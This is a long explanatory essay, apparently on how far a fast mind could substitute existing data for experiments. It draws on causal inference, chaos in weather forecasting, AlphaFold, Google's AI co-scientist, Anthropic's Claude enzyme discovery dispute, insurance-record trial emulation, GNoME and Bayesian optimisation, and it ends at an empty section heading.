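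Yudkowsky's claim is plausible as he worded it, but it overstates how much the falling apple contributes. Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it, and a mind that had explored enough mathematics could list general relativity as a possibility before seeing anything fall. Nordström's mistaken theory would presumably be on the list too. The list would still be useful, because the mind would know which measurements to look for, such as those of Mercury's orbit. If astronomers had already made those measurements, a fast mind could decide between the theories in moments.

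### One set of records, two causes

Sometimes no amount of the same kind of data will settle a question. Suppose the gardener reads a survey of 1,000 gardens and notices that those with many earthworms tend to have good crops:

| | Rich soil | Poor soil |
|---|---|---|
| Many worms | 400 gardens, 360 good crops | 100 gardens, 30 good crops |
| Few worms | 100 gardens, 90 good crops | 400 gardens, 120 good crops |

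Of the 500 gardens with many worms, 78% had good crops, compared with 42% of the rest. The gardener wonders whether to buy worms.

Two explanations fit every number in the table. The first is that worms make soil rich and rich soil produces good crops, so adding worms to every garden would raise the share with good crops from 60% to 78%. The second is that rich soil attracts worms and also produces good crops, but the worms affect neither the soil nor the crops, so adding them would leave the share at 60%. Surveying a million gardens would make the percentages more precise, but it would not show which explanation is right.

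In the survey, 90% of gardens with rich soil had good crops and 30% of those with poor soil did, whether or not they had many worms. If no other variables are involved, this rules out worms helping crops except by improving the soil. The survey cannot show whether worms improve the soil. An experimenter could find out by adding worms to gardens chosen at random, although working out the causes in a system with many variables usually takes more than one experiment.

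The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this distinction. In *3-Layer Causal Hierarchy*, P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to be true, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets x on purpose. P(good crop | worms) is 78% under both explanations, but P(good crop | do(worms)) is 78% under one and 60% under the other.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest level is observational, such as how often gardens with worms do well. The next is interventional, such as what would happen if a gardener added worms. The highest is counterfactual, such as whether a particular garden that did well would have failed without its worms. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that complete knowledge at a higher level also determines the answers at the levels below.

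For almost all causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual questions underdetermined. This is the causal hierarchy theorem, from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, as summarized in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). "Almost all" here means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem holds even with unlimited data and thinking time, so a higher speed-up factor does not help.

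*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves a related result that shows why. Records of a treatment contain the outcomes of the people who received it, but not the outcomes everybody else would have had if they had received it too. Different assumptions about those missing outcomes can therefore give different overall effects and still fit every record. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) describes a similar problem in hospital records, which mix patients' biology with the way each hospital treats them.

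Assumptions can fill the gap. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure that uses a diagram of assumed causes to determine whether the available data can answer a question. If the gardener knew that the soil had been rich before any worms arrived, he could rule out worms as the cause. But he would have to learn about the earlier soil from another source, perhaps older records or an earlier experiment.

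The theorem therefore limits what a fast mind could learn from passive records, but not from published experiments. Such a mind might find that several studies together ruled out all but one explanation, even if none did so alone.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even somebody who knows all the laws and causes may be unable to predict what happens next. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e₀ and doubles every T days, it reaches the largest tolerable size, E, after

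t = T × log₂(E / e₀)

days. The forecast is useful until then. Because of the logarithm, each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of time. If errors double every two days, better measurement extends the forecast as follows:

| Starting error divided by | Days gained |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 |

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argue that chaos limits prediction however intelligent the predictor is. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty unavoidable. A superintelligence could forecast further ahead, but the range of its forecasts would grow only logarithmically with the precision of its measurements.

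In a companion essay, Heninger (2023) gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce makes the uncertainty in the ball's path about five times larger. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and by then nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk squarely or miss it.

Heninger concludes that skill at pinball has a ceiling, but LessWrong replies to *You can't predict a game of pinball* dispute this inference. As Heninger himself notes, good players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up the same ramp again and again, rather than trying to predict 12 bounces. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. One commenter argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but simple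 control systems can hold it in place by correcting it very quickly. Another commenter, in a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, adds that a capable AI would choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events.

The critics are right that a limit on prediction does not limit what somebody can achieve. But their examples of control depend on fast sensors and motors. A control system that received one reading a minute could not hold the gas in place, however quickly it computed between readings.

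Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, even for a superintelligence. They present this as likely but unproven. Individual nerve cells can behave chaotically, but researchers do not know how much this affects what a person does.

### Better starting data for weather forecasts

Heninger and Johnson estimate that chaos in the atmosphere limits useful weather simulations to about ten days, after which the historical average for the place and season is a better guess.

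Better measurements would extend that range only modestly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that starting data with a tenth of today's error would give useful forecasts for about 15 days outside the tropics. The formula gives this five-day gain from a tenfold improvement if errors double every day and a half.

The returns may be even worse than logarithmic. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a simple chaotic model that can be forecast any length of time ahead if the starting error is small enough. But Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts that in 1969 he suggested that forecasts of fluids that move on many scales at once, as air does, have a maximum length that no reduction in the starting error can extend.

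Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so finer measurements go out of date sooner, and each improvement in measurement can extend a weather forecast by less than the one before. Suppose the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, and each later halving adds half as much as the previous one. The total gain then never reaches four days, however many halvings follow. Later researchers have criticised Lorenz's 1969 model for leaving out important processes in the atmosphere.

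Vonich and Hakim challenged the idea of a two-week limit on weather forecasting using GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from weather records for 1979 to 2015. They started with a standard estimate of the state of the atmosphere, ran a forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how to change each starting value to reduce the error, adjusted the values slightly, and repeated the process many times. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020.

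The adjusted data reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases computed more precisely, 15-day forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary five-day ones, and forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. The adjustments were typically about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. Data within the normal margin of error would therefore have produced skillful forecasts much further ahead.

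However, Vonich and Hakim could find those data only because they knew how the weather had turned out, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. Much of the gain was also specific to GraphCast. When they ran another AI model, Pangu-Weather, on the adjusted data, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The adjustments evidently cancelled out some of GraphCast's own faults as well as correcting the data.

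A later study by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakens the case further. Across 36 starting dates in 2017, adjusting the model instead of the data reduced the error over ten days by 76%. Adjusting the data reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both by 80%. The improvement alone therefore could not show whether the data or the model had been wrong.

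They made more progress by accepting a change to the starting data only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this rule, the new starting data alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, but reduced Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. The two models could still share the same faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

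AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. According to Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, other researchers found that such models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. In their 2025 paper, Vonich and Hakim suggest that tiny disturbances may matter less to large weather systems than meteorologists assume. But when they ran GraphCast twice from almost identical starting data, the difference between the runs doubled about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, halving the starting error would extend the forecast by about one day.

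A fast mind could analyse past weather in this way much more quickly than people can. To forecast next month's weather, it would also need better measurements of today's atmosphere, which only more or better instruments could provide. In many chaotic systems, averages are still predictable. For example, anyone with old records can predict that July in Abu Dhabi will be hotter than January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given afternoon a year from now.

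### What simulation adds

People can learn a great deal from simulation, because even simple laws have consequences that nobody can foresee without doing the calculation. But simulation cannot supply a missing law. If Le Verrier had simulated the Solar System using Newton's laws, the simulated Mercury would have lacked the extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century. He could have discovered the problem only by looking at the real Mercury, and he could not have learned from the simulation whether the explanation was an unseen planet or a new theory of gravity.

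When physicists do know the laws, the obstacle can be the amount of computation required. The quantum equations for electrons and atomic nuclei date from the 1920s. In principle, someone could have used them in 1985 to calculate that certain copper oxides would superconduct, before Bednorz and Müller found this by experiment, but an exact calculation was infeasible and still is.

An ordinary computer generally has to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers to describe n particles that can each be in two states. That is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 particles and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A speck of copper oxide contains far more than 300 electrons. A computer with 10,000 times the memory could handle only 13 more particles. Physicists therefore use approximations, which work well for many materials but poorly for copper oxides. A large quantum computer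 might avoid this memory problem, if engineers can build one.

Simulating living things can also take longer than watching them. Researchers who simulate a protein atom by atom usually advance it about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step, and each step needs the result of the one before. If a computer took a microsecond per step, it would need 16 years to simulate one second. Simulating 24 hours of growth in a cell culture would take 1.4 million years, even if the computer could hold all the atoms. Bostrom's emulation would get the result sooner by waiting 27 subjective years for the real culture to grow.

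Coarser models that treat a whole molecule or cell as one unit run much faster, but they include guesses about everything they leave out. Kelly's objection that somebody has to check a simulation against real cells therefore applies most strongly to the models that are fast enough to be useful.

Long before today's language models, the computer scientist Nick Szabo made a related criticism of the idea of runaway machine intelligence. He argued that a program that learns inside a simulation can learn about the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate. A computer can rediscover Kepler's laws from records of planetary orbits within seconds because the system is simple. John Koza spent about 20 years getting programs to evolve inventions, and by Szabo's estimate produced about 20 useful ones, largely electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo thought simulations of most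 other things were too incomplete to be much use. He expected fast progress in fields that computers can simulate well and much slower progress elsewhere.

Some of his criticism is now out of date. He wrote that stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia were nearly meaningless to a computer, but present AI systems learn a great deal from such text. GraphCast also shows that a program can learn to forecast the weather by training on records, without a simulation built from physical laws. Similarly, AI systems that predict protein shapes learned from shapes that people had measured.

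But those successes depend on records that cover the case in question. GraphCast's training data include the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the world by about half a degree, but nothing close to the size of Mount Tambora's eruption in 1815. A forecast of the weather after another eruption that large would have to rely mainly on the laws of physics and older, sparser records.

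## Cases where existing data was used in place of experiments

Weather records suited GraphCast because they cover the same few quantities across the whole globe over decades. Researchers in other fields have also tried to use existing data to answer questions that would normally need an experiment. In several well-known cases someone also ran the experiment, so the prediction can be compared with its result.

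### Fish oil for cold fingers

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read reports that patients tend to have thick blood and sticky platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. He also read reports from a separate field that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other, and nobody seemed to have combined their results. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment.

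His method is now called literature-based discovery. If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, a reader of both can suggest that A affects C. The suggestion may still be wrong. For example, fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or the thick blood might be a result of the syndrome rather than a cause.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial that tested the idea. For 12 weeks, 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long the blood kept flowing. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold no longer set off an attack in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients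 whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The trial reports a 5% probability of the difference between five of 11 and one of nine arising by chance, but counting the ways that six recoveries could fall among 20 patients gives about 12%. The trial's abstract gives fish oil's known effects on blood vessels as the reason for the test and doesn't mention Swanson, so his paper may not have prompted it.

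In 1988 Swanson used the same method to link magnesium deficiency to migraine. Two trials published in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, attacks fell by 42% on magnesium and 16% on placebo, while the other found no benefit.

Swanson found an idea worth testing by reading rather than by running experiments. A faster reader could find far more such ideas, but would soon have too many to test. Ten thousand medical topics make about 50 million pairs, and if only one pair in a thousand looked promising, there would still be 50,000 trials to run. Developers have often tested programs that automate the method by checking whether they rediscover Swanson's links, which is poor evidence of how many of the programs' new suggestions are true.

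### Google's AI co-scientist

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) introduces Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. One test of the system used a result that had not yet been published, so the system could not look it up.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying a family of genetic elements that spread between bacteria. To spread, an element needs a particle with a head, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the next bacterium. These elements make their own heads but no tails. The team wanted to know how the same elements had got into quite different species. Their experiments showed that the heads can join tails from many viruses, and that the tail determines which species the particle can enter.

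Penadés's team gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle and some background. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked highest matched the team's unpublished answer. Penadés told the BBC that having this hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

New Scientist then pointed out that much of the answer was already public. The team's 2023 paper, which was among the material they gave the system, reported that the elements take tails from viruses to spread. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from a virus infecting the same cell. The missing step was that it could also use tails from elsewhere, including from viruses that infect other species. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were in print and said the system had put them together.

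That makes the result similar to Swanson's, but still useful, because researchers who knew the 2023 paper better than anyone had needed a long time to take the last step. But this was a single puzzle, chosen by people who knew its solution, so it can't be used to estimate how often the highest-ranked hypothesis is wrong. In another test, the system suggested drugs that worked against liver scarring in laboratory tissue. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that such drugs were already well known to counter scarring.

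Without the decade of experiments, nobody would have known that the first of the five hypotheses was right. The co-scientist could have shortened the project by suggesting the right experiment sooner, but the team would still have had to run it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

Biologists have collected DNA from seawater, soil and many other places much faster than they can study it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the DNA databases double in size every four years. Ordinary search programs find only the features someone has specified, so an expert has to read through the results to notice anything odd.

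Yoon and his colleagues at Anthropic had copies of its Claude model search 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, without human input, and produced 19 reports for people to review. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* cites a statement from Anthropic that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

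One agent found a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. Beside that gene are a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The agents could check part of this without a laboratory. They found the raw data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by such a virus. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNA from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA, so the repeats were evidently doing something. Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in their laboratory that the repeats produce separate short RNAs. According to Constantin, the scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows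 what the system is for.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the result on 23 September and credited Claude with making the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists." A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work but had regularly used Claude, and Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

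Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. According to Scripps News, Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also found no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished results.

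There are other reasons to doubt that the agents started from nothing. Anthropic's scientists gave them five examples of reverse transcriptases and have not published the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that a 2021 paper had already described an enzyme of this kind in one virus, along with the noncoding DNA beside it. Anthropic claims to be the first to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and the partner gene.

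The dispute matters a lot for credit and for estimates of how fast Claude works. If unpublished drafts or well-aimed hints led the agents to the enzymes, then 21.5 hours is the time they needed to follow a lead, and finding one from scratch might take much longer. The dispute matters less for the question of what existing data can do, because either way the decisive clue was in public data that other people had collected for another purpose. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 while searching for new reverse transcriptases, and according to The Irish Times, he and his colleagues identified the repeats with help from the same 2022 experiment that the agents used.

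Both groups now need a laboratory to go further. Scripps News quotes Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and brain imaging at King's College London, as saying that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, experimenters usually have to crystallise the protein and scatter X-rays off it, or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope. Either method can take months or years. Experimenters deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held about 170,000 when the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on it.

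AlphaFold 2 also learned from the amino-acid sequences of related proteins in different species. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues about the protein's shape even when nobody has measured it.

A contest called CASP is an unusually good test of structure prediction because it uses protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. The organisers collect these every two years, and contestants predict them from the sequences alone. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of each protein, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted structures,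 over a thousand times the number it started with.

Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold more strictly by comparing its predictions with 102 maps from X-ray experiments. These maps show where the electrons are, and experimenters then fit a model of the protein to them. The researchers had prepared the maps without using any model that might bias them. AlphaFold's predictions had an average correlation with the maps of 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the models that experimenters had deposited. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or twisted overall, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.67.

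Some disagreement between structures is normal because proteins are flexible. When the same protein is crystallised in two different ways, the structures typically differ by 0.6 ångströms. AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the experimental structures by 1.0 ångström. AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which helps show where an experiment is most needed, but about a tenth of the highest-confidence parts were still badly wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. For example, crystallographers now routinely use them as a first guess when interpreting a new map.

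How much experimental work remains depends on the question. A biologist can usually rely on the prediction to learn which family an unknown protein belongs to, but a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket a few ångströms wide has to be more careful.

### Complexes, binding and motion

A chemist designing a drug also needs to know where it will sit on the protein, how tightly it will bind, and how the protein will move. There is less experimental data on each of these than on the shapes of single proteins, so the predictions are worse.

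AlphaFold 3 (Abramson et al., 2024) predicts how proteins fit together with other proteins, DNA and small molecules such as drugs. In a standard test with 428 protein structures, it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its real position about 76% of the time. An established program did so about 52% of the time, even though it started from the protein's measured structure.

But many test cases resemble structures in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 newer complexes and found that AlphaFold 3 and similar models did much worse on those least like their training data. Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the amino acids that hold a molecule in place, so that it should no longer bind. The models often put the molecule in the same pocket anyway. They had apparently learned where such molecules usually bind, but not enough about what makes them bind there.

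In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in Škrinjar's collection. The company has not released the model, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

Binding strength is harder to learn from existing data, because laboratories measure it using different methods and conditions. Boltz-2, a freely available model that researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion released in 2025, learned from a large collection of these measurements. Its developers report that it comes close to the accuracy of detailed physical simulations while running about a thousand times faster. A chemist could use it to rank a million candidate drugs and make only the few dozen ranked highest, which would still need laboratory testing.

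Motion is the least developed of the three. Most structures in the Protein Data Bank show a protein held in place by a crystal or ice. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs act on, is open when nothing is attached to it and closes around a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

Microsoft's BioEmu (Lewis and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the whole range of shapes a protein takes. There were too few measurements of moving proteins to train it on, so its developers added more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, which is about 10¹⁴ steps of computation at the usual step length. They also used more than 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability, which helped correct errors in the simulations.

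### Drug trials from insurance records

When a patient in the United States fills a prescription or goes into hospital, an insurer usually keeps a record. These records cover many millions of people, so researchers can compare patients who took different drugs without running a trial. But if doctors give the newer drug to healthier patients, it will look better than it is.

In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomised trials using three American insurance databases. For each trial, they selected patients who would have qualified for it and had just started one of the drugs being compared. They matched each patient on one drug with a patient on the other who was similar in age, diagnoses, earlier prescriptions and other recorded characteristics. They published their plan for each comparison before carrying it out, so that they could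 not adjust the method until the answer looked right.

| Trials | Number | Correlation between trials and records | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.91 |
| Close imitation possible | 16 | 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Only loose imitation possible | 16 | 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.83 |

Some trials were impossible to imitate closely with insurers' records. A trial might start treatment in hospital, where insurers often do not record individual drugs. It might begin with a test period to exclude people who cannot tolerate the drug, or make patients stop a medicine that doctors would normally let them continue. An analysis of the records then measures something slightly different from what the trial measured, so the two results can differ even if both are right.

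Wang and colleagues had not planned to split the trials this way, so the contrast may be partly luck. The correlation of 0.93 also does not mean that the records and the trials gave the same estimates, because records that made every drug look 20% better than it is could still correlate perfectly with the trials. Across all 32 trials, the estimate from the records fell within the trial's margin of error about two thirds of the time.

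Even so, this is strong evidence that careful analysis can recover what a trial would find, at least for some questions. Researchers can also judge how closely an analysis will imitate a trial before they see any results, so they have a rough idea of when to trust it.

Research on hormone treatment after the menopause shows how badly a less careful analysis can go wrong. For years, studies of women who chose to take hormones suggested that the treatment protected them from heart disease. In 2002 a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women found slightly more heart disease among those who took one common combination of hormones. In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the largest older studies, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, as a trial would. This removed most of the contradiction. The older data had contained the right answer,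 but researchers looked for it only because the trial had contradicted the earlier findings.

A mind that worked 10,000 times faster could run every comparison of this kind between drugs already on the market, and some of the results would probably be valuable. But it could not have run one for pelacarsen, because nobody took the drug outside its trials, so insurers had no records of its effects.

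### What a gene change does to a cell

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. People have about 20,000 genes, which makes 200 million pairs, so nobody will ever test every combination even in one type of cell. A model that could predict the results would replace many experiments.

Several groups have trained large models for this purpose. One group trained scGPT on measurements of 33 million human cells, hoping it would learn general rules about how genes affect each other.

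Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five of these large models and two other deep-learning models with methods simple enough to work out on paper. In one test, the researchers gave the models the results of switching on each of 100 genes by itself and 62 pairs of genes together. The models then had to predict the results for 62 more pairs. The simple method added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to multiplying them. If switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and switching on gene B triples it, the method predicts that switching on both will multiply it by six. None of the seven models predicted the results better than this method. In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was not changed in the training data. None of them consistently beat a basic linear formula, or even the average of the effects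 in the training data.

The training data may be much of the problem. Most of the 33 million cells were undisturbed, so they show which genes tend to be active together but not what happens when a gene is changed.

Miller and colleagues (2025) replied that the scoring was unfair because common error measures give good scores to models that predict very little change, and that deep-learning models do beat simple methods on better-designed measures. Suppose, for example, that a gene change shifts the activity of 50 genes by one unit each and leaves another 4,950 alone. A forecast of no change has a total squared error of 50. A model that finds all 50 genes but predicts only half of each shift has an error of 12.5 on those genes. If it is also wrong by a tenth of a unit on each of the others, that adds 49.5, for a total of 62. The model scores worse than the forecast of no change, although a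 biologist would find it far more useful.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had a similar problem with a public contest in 2025. Some entrants found they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions in ways that had no biological meaning.

*Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole et al., 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested more than 600 models on several tasks and measures. Some large models did no better than simple methods, but others were clearly better, and with enough data the best came close to what the researchers consider the highest possible accuracy. The 2025 result therefore no longer holds for the field as a whole. But good predictions still depend on data from many experiments of the same kind, and predicting how a new cell type or a whole tissue will respond is harder than filling in gaps in a large experiment.

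### Crystals that nobody has made

Chemists looking for a better battery or superconductor want to know which combinations of elements form stable crystals. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Physicists can estimate a crystal's energy with a quantum calculation that usually takes hours on a computer, whereas making a new compound may take weeks and often fails.

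*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a DeepMind system that started from about 48,000 crystals already identified as stable. GNoME proposed new crystals, checked them with quantum calculations, learned from the results and proposed more. At first fewer than 6% of its proposals passed the check, but by the end more than 80% did. It found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials. Removing those that were less stable than others on the list left 381,000.

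Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that the calculation picks out real materials. This number doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the rest. It also doesn't show that GNoME helped anyone make a material, since these chemists had not been working from its list. Even with robots doing the mixing and heating, a laboratory making ten attempts a day would need more than a century to try all 381,000.

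Materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known materials, with one element swapped for a similar one. Around 18,000 contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them useless for almost any product.

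The calculation also assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. Suppose it predicts a compound in which atoms of two similar metals form alternating layers. GNoME's list would include this compound as new, but in a hot furnace the two metals may mix at random, and the result may be a material that chemists have known for decades.

A crystal must be more than stable to be useful in a battery. Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 crystals that might conduct lithium well enough, but this was also a prediction, and somebody has to make and measure each one to find out whether it does.

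### Why protein shapes worked best

AlphaFold had two advantages that none of the other projects fully shared. Experimenters had already measured about 170,000 protein structures and recorded them in a common format, as lists of atoms and their positions. CASP's organisers could also score a prediction with little extra work, because a laboratory had already measured the structure.

The other cases lack suitable data, a quick and reliable check, or both. GNoME's check is easy to run, but it tests a material's calculated energy, not the result of making the material. Data from gene-change experiments are now plentiful for a few types of cell, but researchers still disagree about how to score the predictions. Insurance records are also plentiful, but insurers collect them to pay bills, and the only sure check on an answer is a trial that takes years. Swanson had no data on fish oil in Raynaud's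 patients, so he could offer only a good guess.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw the same contrast between mathematics, where checks cost almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. It also describes Claude's analysis of a contract laboratory's raw measurements of chemical compounds. Claude took about 20 minutes and got a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%, but the laboratory first had to have the compounds and run its instruments.

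A fast mind might have predicted protein shapes from existing data years before AlphaFold 2 did. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) built an open copy of AlphaFold 2, called OpenFold, and found that training it on only 10,000 protein chains gave nearly the same accuracy as training it on more than ten times as many. The Protein Data Bank held about 10,000 structures by around 1999, two decades before AlphaFold 2. Those structures were less varied than a sample of today's, and biologists had collected far fewer sequences of related proteins, so the gain might have been ten years rather than twenty. In 1971 the archive held only seven structures, and the same mind would have had to wait for crystallographers to determine more.

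## Choosing, combining and automating experiments

The crystallographers who filled the Protein Data Bank usually chose a protein because people wanted to know its shape, not because the result would most improve a prediction program. A mind that spends most of its time waiting for experiments has good reason to choose them by how much it expects to learn. It can also run many experiments at once and have robots or people carry them out.

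### Bayesian optimisation, one step at a time

Suppose a chemist is looking for the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction. Each run takes a day, and she can set her equipment to any multiple of ten from 20 °C to 90 °C. So far, a run at 30 °C has yielded 40% and a run at 70 °C has yielded 60%. She could try all eight temperatures. But if she could also adjust five other conditions, with eight settings each, there would be 262,144 combinations.

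Bayesian optimisation, a common way to choose the next run, starts with a model of what the chemist expects. Here she expects a yield of about 50%, give or take 20 percentage points, and similar yields at similar temperatures. In her model, a Gaussian process, the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/800), which is 0.88 for ten degrees and 0.14 for forty.

The model then combines these expectations with the two results. It predicts a yield for every untried temperature, with a margin of uncertainty that is narrow near temperatures she has tried and wide far from them. A simple rule for choosing the next run adds the predicted yield to the margin, so a temperature scores well if its yield is probably high or if she knows little about it.

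| Temperature | Prediction after two runs | Score | Prediction after three runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 50 ± 12 | 62 | 52 ± 11 | 63 |
| 60 °C | 56 ± 8 | 64 | 59 ± 7 | 66 |
| 80 °C | 60 ± 9 | 69 | 56 ± 3 | 59 |
| 90 °C | 57 ± 16 | 73 | already tried | |

After two runs, 80 °C has the highest predicted yield in the table, but 90 °C has the highest score because the chemist knows less about it. She runs the reaction at 90 °C and gets a 50% yield. Adding this result to the model lowers the prediction for 80 °C and shrinks its margin, so the next run should be at 60 °C. She repeats the cycle until the scores indicate little room for improvement or her budget runs out.

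An ordinary computer does this calculation in a fraction of a second, so a faster mind would save almost no time here. But it might choose better experiments by starting from a better model. If it worked out from the chemistry that the product breaks down above 85 °C, it would not spend a day testing 90 °C.

### How many experiments this saves

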